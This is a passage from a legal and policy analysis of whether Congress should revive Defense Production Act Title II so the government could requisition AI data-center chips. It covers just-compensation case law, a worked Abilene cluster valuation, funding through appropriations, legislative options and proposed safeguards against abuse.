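If the government took Oracle's lease of the buildings outright, it would separately owe Oracle the market value of the remaining years minus the rent Oracle had agreed to pay for them, under the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946). Oracle would therefore get little for a lease at the market rent. One of the tenants in that case got nothing, because its lease ended automatically on condemnation.

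The government might also avoid paying by ordering a cluster shut down instead of using it. In 1942 it closed gold mines, without taking possession of them, to free workers and equipment for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.*, the US Supreme Court (1958) held that the closure was not a taking. An order to halt a training run might therefore require no payment if Congress had authorized it, whereas seizing the same chips to stop them running would.

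| Loss | Would the government pay? |
|---|---|
| Market value of the chips on the day of the taking | Yes |
| Price increase caused by private demand | Yes |
| Price increase caused by the government's demand for those chips | No |
| Difference between the purchase price and a lower market price | No |
| Normal aging during temporary use | Yes, through the rent |
| Damage beyond normal wear during temporary use | Yes |
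| Lost profits after a permanent taking | No |
| Lost customers after a temporary taking | Only if the owner proves their value to a buyer |
| A customer's loss of reserved computing time | Usually not |

### Buying one cluster: a worked example

Suppose the President requisitions all the computers in one Abilene building, with 50,000 chips, and takes full ownership. The figures below rest on four assumptions:

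- The computers would sell for $3 billion on the day of the taking, or $60,000 per chip including its share of servers and networking.
- The President values them at $2.4 billion.
- Oracle refuses the award, and a court decides on $3 billion exactly two years later.
- Simple interest runs at 6 percent a year on the unpaid amount. The lower courts used this rate in *Kimball Laundry*.

| Step | Amount |
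|---|---|
| President's award | $2.4 billion |
| Prompt payment of 75 percent | $1.8 billion |
| Balance after the court's decision | $1.2 billion |
| Interest for two years | $144 million |
| Total | $3.144 billion |

Section 201 did not mention interest, but in *Phelps v. United States* (1927) the US Supreme Court agreed with an owner that just compensation had to include something for a delay in payment, because a late payment was worth less than a prompt one. At 4 percent, Oracle would get $96 million in interest instead of $144 million.

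Oracle would not bear the chips' loss of value during the lawsuit. Even if newer chips had pushed their price down to $1 billion by the time of the judgment, the court would still use the $3 billion they were worth when the government took them. It would also base interest on the $3 billion.

Oracle would have $1.8 billion but would need about $3 billion to buy similar machines, assuming anyone had them for sale. If the cluster had been bringing in $1.3 billion a year, the government would not owe that revenue on top of the market price, because the price already reflects what buyers expect such machines to earn. But the price would not compensate Oracle for the months it would spend waiting for replacements.

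### Six months' use of the same cluster

Rental prices for AI chips depend on the model, the length of the contract and how scarce chips are that month, so a court would want price quotes from around the day of the taking. Suppose the machines are available around the clock and a customer would pay $2.50 per chip per hour under a multi-year contract, $3 for a six-month block, and $4 when renting by the hour.

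Six months is about 4,380 hours, so 50,000 chips provide 219 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the rent comes to $657 million. The long-term rate would give about $548 million and the hourly rate $876 million. Under *General Motors*, a court should reject the long-term rate as the measure of compensation, though it could consider that rate as evidence. The hourly rate seems too high because it includes a margin for hours when nobody rents the machines.

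The $3 rate includes electricity, the building, staff and everything else needed to run the chips. If the government requisitioned only the use of the chips, it would pay for these other costs separately. Assuming these other costs make up a fifth of the price, rent for the chips alone would be about $526 million. Electricity would be a small part of the other costs. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, running the building's 103 megawatts of equipment for six months would cost about $27 million.

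Rent has to cover depreciation, which is a much bigger cost for chips than it was for washing machines. If the cluster lost 15 percent of its $3 billion value in six months, depreciation would take up $450 million of the $526 million rent. The laundry's owners had asked for the difference between the property's value at the start and at the end, and the Court refused, partly because they would then have received nothing if the property had held its value. A chip owner would also lose under that method, getting $450 million but no return on its investment.

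Using the cluster for six months would thus cost slightly more than a fifth of its purchase price. The estimate excludes damage and any provable loss of customers, and assumes the government returns the machines on time.

### Where the money would come from

A law that lets the President take property does not by itself provide the money to pay for it. The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing the government to payments before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. Officials who knowingly break that rule can face criminal penalties.

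In the worked example, the agency might pay only $1.8 billion at first, but it would need $2.4 billion before it issued the order, because Oracle could accept the whole award.

The Defense Department could use money Congress had already given it for computing, if the taking served the same purpose. It could also move money between accounts. In recent years Congress has let it transfer roughly $6 billion to $8 billion a year for unforeseen, higher-priority military needs, enough for one building but not the whole campus. Using the Defense Production Act Fund would require a change in the law, because its money is for Title III.

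The balance owed after a lawsuit could instead come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no upper limit. The fund pays court judgments and settlements against the United States when no other money is available for them. Before Congress created it in 1956, an owner who won a suit over a Korean War requisition would generally have had to wait for Congress to appropriate the money.

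The fund cannot pay the President's original award, because that is not a judgment. It could probably pay the $1.2 billion balance and the $144 million in interest after Oracle won its case. That would give an agency a reason to set its award too low, because it would pay $1.8 billion from its own budget and the fund would cover more than $1.3 billion. Agencies have less opportunity to do this in condemnation cases, because they normally pay the final award from their own appropriations as a cost of acquiring the property.

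These sums are large compared with what Congress usually provides for the DPA. The CARES Act of 2020 provided $1 billion and the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 provided $10 billion, mainly for medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress added $500 million in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and $1 billion in the 2025 budget reconciliation law. Six months' use of one Abilene building would use about two-thirds of the 2025 amount, and buying its computers would cost three times that amount.

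Congress appropriates more than $800 billion a year for defense. Taking the entire Abilene campus at Epoch AI's cost estimate of $31.2 billion would use nearly 4 percent of that, though the actual price would depend on the market on the day of the taking. The President would have to ask Congress for the money before taking the campus.

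## How Congress could restore the power, and the case for and against

Congress would have to pass a new law to bring back Title II, either on its own or as part of a bill renewing the DPA. No member of Congress, agency or research group appears to have proposed this for AI or computing. But politicians and researchers have long argued about the powers that remain in the Act, and many of their arguments would apply to a revived Title II.

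### Adding a title when the DPA is renewed

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would be the natural place for a new requisition power because it already rewrites much of the statute. Members of both parties introduced it in February 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it on March 4 and filed its report on April 15, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor. The Congressional Research Service gives an April date for the vote, but that is probably the date of the report. If the bill doesn't pass both houses before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

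The committee would be unlikely to accept an unrestricted requisition power. Its members voted unanimously to limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, and would probably want at least the same limit on taking property. The bill would also move many Title III decisions from the President to agency officials. It would do much less on AI, setting up a subcommittee of officials to study how new technologies, including AI and semiconductors, affect national defense.

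Congress could instead attach a new title to the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the military. In December 2025 that act included a DPA renewal introduced by Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025). This route would let the armed services committees make the military case for computing power. But congressional leaders might drop a requisition clause if it threatened to delay the rest of the bill.

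A stopgap funding law would be a poor way to restore the power. The DPA section in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) only replaces one end date with another. House leaders passed that stopgap in September under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). Adding a new power to take private property could easily lose such a bill the votes it needs.

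The House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over the DPA because the 1950 Act included price and credit controls. Neenan and Nicastro note that the two committees kept the Act after those controls ended. Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes continuing tension over this because the Defense Department uses the Act most often. In 1950, House rules sent each bill to a single committee, but since 1975 they have allowed a bill to go to several. A bill on taking data centers might also go to the committees on armed services, commerce and the judiciary, and any of them could slow it down.

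Members of Congress would probably disagree about which department should hold the power. The Defense Department knows what computing it needs, but it would be judging its own request. The Commerce Department would be more detached, though it might know less about classified military work.

Members of Congress would also disagree about money. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is nearly as much as the Abilene campus is estimated to have cost. The request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, and members who supported those programs would not want the money spent on a computing cluster.

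### Passing a separate law

A separate law could cover only computing equipment and the sites that house it. It could have its own definition of national defense, so changes to the DPA's definition would not widen the law's scope, and its own end date, so it would not lapse whenever Congress was late in renewing the DPA.

The drafters of a separate statute would have to copy several provisions from the DPA. Without an equivalent of section 707, for example, OpenAI might sue Oracle for damages after Oracle handed over its chips. The statute would also need its own rules on court orders and demands for information, whereas a new title of the DPA could use those already in the Act.

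A separate bill would also have no deadline for passage. Congress has to act on the DPA every time its powers are about to expire, but it could leave a requisition bill in committee for years. Members might prefer a separate law on drafting grounds and still choose the DPA renewal because it is more likely to pass.

### What people have proposed instead

The 2026 entries in GovInfo's *Defense Production Act*, an index to the Congressional Record, include bills on medical supplies and skilled labor, but no entry mentions requisition. Tirumala (2026), in *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, discusses how the government could apply the Act's existing mobilization powers to current problems. The National Taxpayers Union, by contrast, calls on Congress in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* to reevaluate the Act because of how Presidents have used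 it.

The nearest proposals for government control of AI developers are three bills that would regulate advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

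These bills would restrict what a company does with its models, whereas Title II would let the government take the company's property or the use of it. A developer whose model was blocked under one of the bills would keep its chips and could use them for something else. If the government requisitioned the chips, it could use them for its own work, but the developer could still release a model it had already trained and stored elsewhere.

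### Which aims need a taking?

| Aim | Would the government have to take property? | Other means |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what a developer is training | No | Required reports or evaluators inside the company |
| Prevent the release of a dangerous model | No | A power to block or approve releases |
| Stop a training run | No | A stop order, if Congress authorized one |
| Use chips that a company rents out | Rarely | A purchase or a priority order |
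| Use chips that a company keeps for its own work | Possibly | Allocation, if courts read that power broadly |
| Control a building used for secret work | Only if the owner refuses a deal | A lease or a government data center |
| Keep a site permanently | Only if the owner refuses to sell | A purchase |

Most safety aims do not require a taking. If a company ignored a stop order, a court could fine it for contempt or have marshals cut the power, and the government would not need to own the chips. A stop order would also be cheaper, because it might not require compensation.

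The best case for a taking is an urgent military need for chips whose owner will not rent them out, such as those at Meta's Prometheus site. The law does not cover this narrow set of cases. If an attack destroyed military data centers, the government might need a site like Prometheus within days, and regulating Meta's models would not provide one.

Other federal seizure statutes cover only part of what Title II did. PolicyRisk's *Procurement of Ships and Material During War* reproduces 50 U.S.C. 82, which lets the President take over any factory "in time of war", within limits that include paying compensation. That law defines a factory to include a building used for "any process", so the government could argue that it covers a data center. The owner could reply that the rest of the definition concerns places that make physical things. Section 18 of the military draft law, 50 U.S.C. 3816,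 is also still in force, but it depends on a compulsory order for goods, and computing time is a service. The atomic energy law covers only nuclear production sites. In a declared war the President might manage without Title II, but these laws provide no clear way to take a commercial computing cluster in a crisis short of war.

### The arguments and the replies

Supporters of reviving Title II could argue that officials without a lawful way to take property will use improvised pressure instead, as Defense Secretary Hegseth did when he threatened Anthropic. Under Title II, he would have had to identify the property, make the three findings and pay for the property.

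Opponents could reply that reviving the power would give officials another threat without removing the ones they already have. Hegseth wanted different contract terms, and an official in his position could offer not to requisition a company's chips if it accepted them. Congress could prohibit such bargaining, but a company might find it hard to prove what an official had said in a private meeting.

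Supporters' better argument comes from the steel seizure case. If Title II were in force and a President took a cluster without following it, a court could find, as the justices did in 1952, that he had bypassed the procedure Congress provided. Today both sides can argue over what the lapse of Title II means. Opponents could answer that Congress only needs to pass a short law forbidding the seizure of computing equipment without specific authority. That would be simpler, but it would leave the government without a lawful way to replace destroyed military data centers quickly.

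#### Readiness for a crisis

Restoring the power before a crisis would avoid the delay of passing a law during one. The DPA took 51 days to enact in 1950. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. A requisition law could take effect on the day the President signed it, but the government would still need money before using it.

Laws written in a hurry may also treat owners worse. The 1942 condemnation law, for example, treated them worse than the 1951 amendment did. If Congress wrote a computing law now, owners would have time to ask for protections like the deposit that the amendment required.

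The argument against keeping the power ready for emergencies is that a President could also use it when there is no emergency. The requirement of an immediate need would help, but the President would decide whether the need existed, and courts tend to defer to Presidents on defense. Congress could instead keep an unpassed draft in reserve, like the Defense Resources Act, which would avoid that risk but save little time. Readiness is a good reason to restore the power only if the law also gives someone outside the executive branch a way to stop its misuse.

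#### Abuse

A President could use requisition to punish a critic or help a friendly company. For example, officials could take a developer's cluster and hire a competitor to run it. The developer would be paid for the machines but might lose months of work, and the competitor would learn how the network was set up.

Recent spending under the DPA gives opponents some support. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), published less than two weeks before the midterm elections, reported new money for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Party support for such projects shows how easily policy goals and favoritism can overlap when officials choose among companies. It does not prove favoritism, because an administration might fund the projects to get more gas.

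Members of Congress have disagreed over how far a President should go in using the DPA. The Congressional Research Service notes that some opposed President Biden's use of it for clean energy, while others had urged President Trump to use it faster during the pandemic. If Congress restored the requisition power, later Presidents would have it too. Farber (2026) remarks in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that a truly socialist President would do well to read the DPA carefully.

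Supporters could reply that having to pay would discourage abuse, because taking even one large building's chips might cost billions of dollars. That gives some protection against permanent takings, but less against a short occupation, which could cost far less and still ruin a training run. H.R. 7688 offers a partial remedy. It would bar Title III money from going to companies in which the President, the Vice President, certain officials or their close relatives hold at least 20 percent of any class of shares. Congress could apply the same rule to any company hired to run a requisitioned cluster.

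#### Harm to investment

Data centers depend on borrowed money, and a lender might charge more interest if the government could take the building or its chips. Paying just compensation would reduce the lender's risk but not remove it, because payment could be late and would usually exclude lost profits.

This cost depends mainly on how likely investors think a taking is. Suppose investors in a $3 billion cluster see a 1 percent chance each year of a taking that would leave them with uncompensated losses of 20 percent of its value. Their expected loss is $6 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the cluster's value. If they think the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss rises to $60 million a year, enough to affect where they build.

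Supporters could say that investors already face unpredictable threats and might prefer a written procedure with guaranteed payment. That argument is reasonable if the conditions for requisition are narrow. But if a President could requisition chips whenever he wanted to beat a foreign competitor, investors would have to treat a taking as an ordinary business risk. The Korean War tells us little about the effect on investors, because the government also financed much new production and there are few signs that it used Title II.

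#### The widening definition of national defense

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes how a law for wartime mobilization became "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Grabow blames administrations of both parties for using an ever-expanding definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries.

Presidents have often put the Act to wider use. Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning* recounts that President Clinton used it to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to California's largest electricity provider. In 2011 President Obama used it to make telecommunications companies disclose foreign-made components in their networks. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump determined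 that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk. Remarks in the Senate in January 2026 urged the President to declare a housing emergency and use the Act to get more homes built.

Congress made some of this expansion itself, adding emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. H.R. 7688 would add public health emergencies. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, argues that the definition is so ambiguous that a President has almost limitless opportunity to use the Act.

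Grabow's objection applies with more force to requisition than to subsidies. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of a bad subsidy, and a company can turn one down, but it can't refuse a requisition. Under the Act's current definition of "national defense", a President could try to justify taking a computing cluster to manage the electricity grid or respond to a hurricane.

Supporters could answer that a revived section could define "national defense" more narrowly, limiting it to military operations and defense against an attack. The requirement of an immediate need would exclude many other uses. This is a good answer to the problem with today's definition, but a later Congress could widen the new one too, as it has widened the DPA's. Putting the narrow definition in a separate law would lower that risk, because a routine DPA renewal would be less likely to change it.

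### Safeguards

An end date would make Congress reconsider the power only if members debated the renewal. Renewing the DPA has become routine, and the September 2026 extension took a single sentence. A requisition title should therefore have its own end date, as Title II did in 1953. Congress should also provide that owners keep their rights to payment and to the return of their property if the title lapses during a taking.

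The President should also have to declare an emergency specifically for taking computing equipment. An existing emergency should not be enough, because dozens are usually in force. Congress could make the declaration expire after 30 days unless both houses passed a law to extend it. Congress could not copy the 1950 provision that let both houses end a power without the President's signature, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

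Officials should report to Congress soon after each taking. H.R. 7688's rules for government purchases of company shares are a useful model. They would give officials 10 days to send the responsible committees all relevant documents and certify that the investment served the Act's purposes. A Senate defense panel has proposed similar controls on the Pentagon's shareholdings, including an oversight board and briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). For a requisition, officials could send the order, the evidence for the three findings and their valuation of the property, with secret material in a separate document.

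A reporting requirement needs a penalty, because a President may otherwise ignore it. In 2009 Congress set up a committee of officials to coordinate use of the DPA and told the President to appoint its executive director. No President did, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2014. A requisition law could end the government's right to use the property if a required report was late.

The President should not be able to waive any of these conditions. Title III also has limits, but it lets the President waive many of them in an emergency or to avert a serious shortage. The Congressional Research Service found that Presidents do this with some regularity, and Trump did so in each of several energy decisions in April 2026. H.R. 7688 would remove that waiver. If a requisition law had a similar waiver, owners would have little protection in the emergencies and shortages the law was written for.

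Court review would help an individual owner most, because the 1950 text provided for lawsuits only over the price. Congress could let the owner challenge the three findings before a designated court within seven days, and require the court to rule within another fourteen days. Judges could examine secret evidence in private.

Congress would face a difficult choice over whether the government could use the chips before the court ruled. Waiting could take up to three weeks during an attack, but if the government could start immediately, a short job might be over before the owner won. A reasonable compromise would be to let the government start work at once but bar it from selling or moving the chips, or erasing the owner's files, until the court ruled. If the court held the findings unlawful, the government should have to return the machines and pay for all the harm it caused, including lost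 profits.
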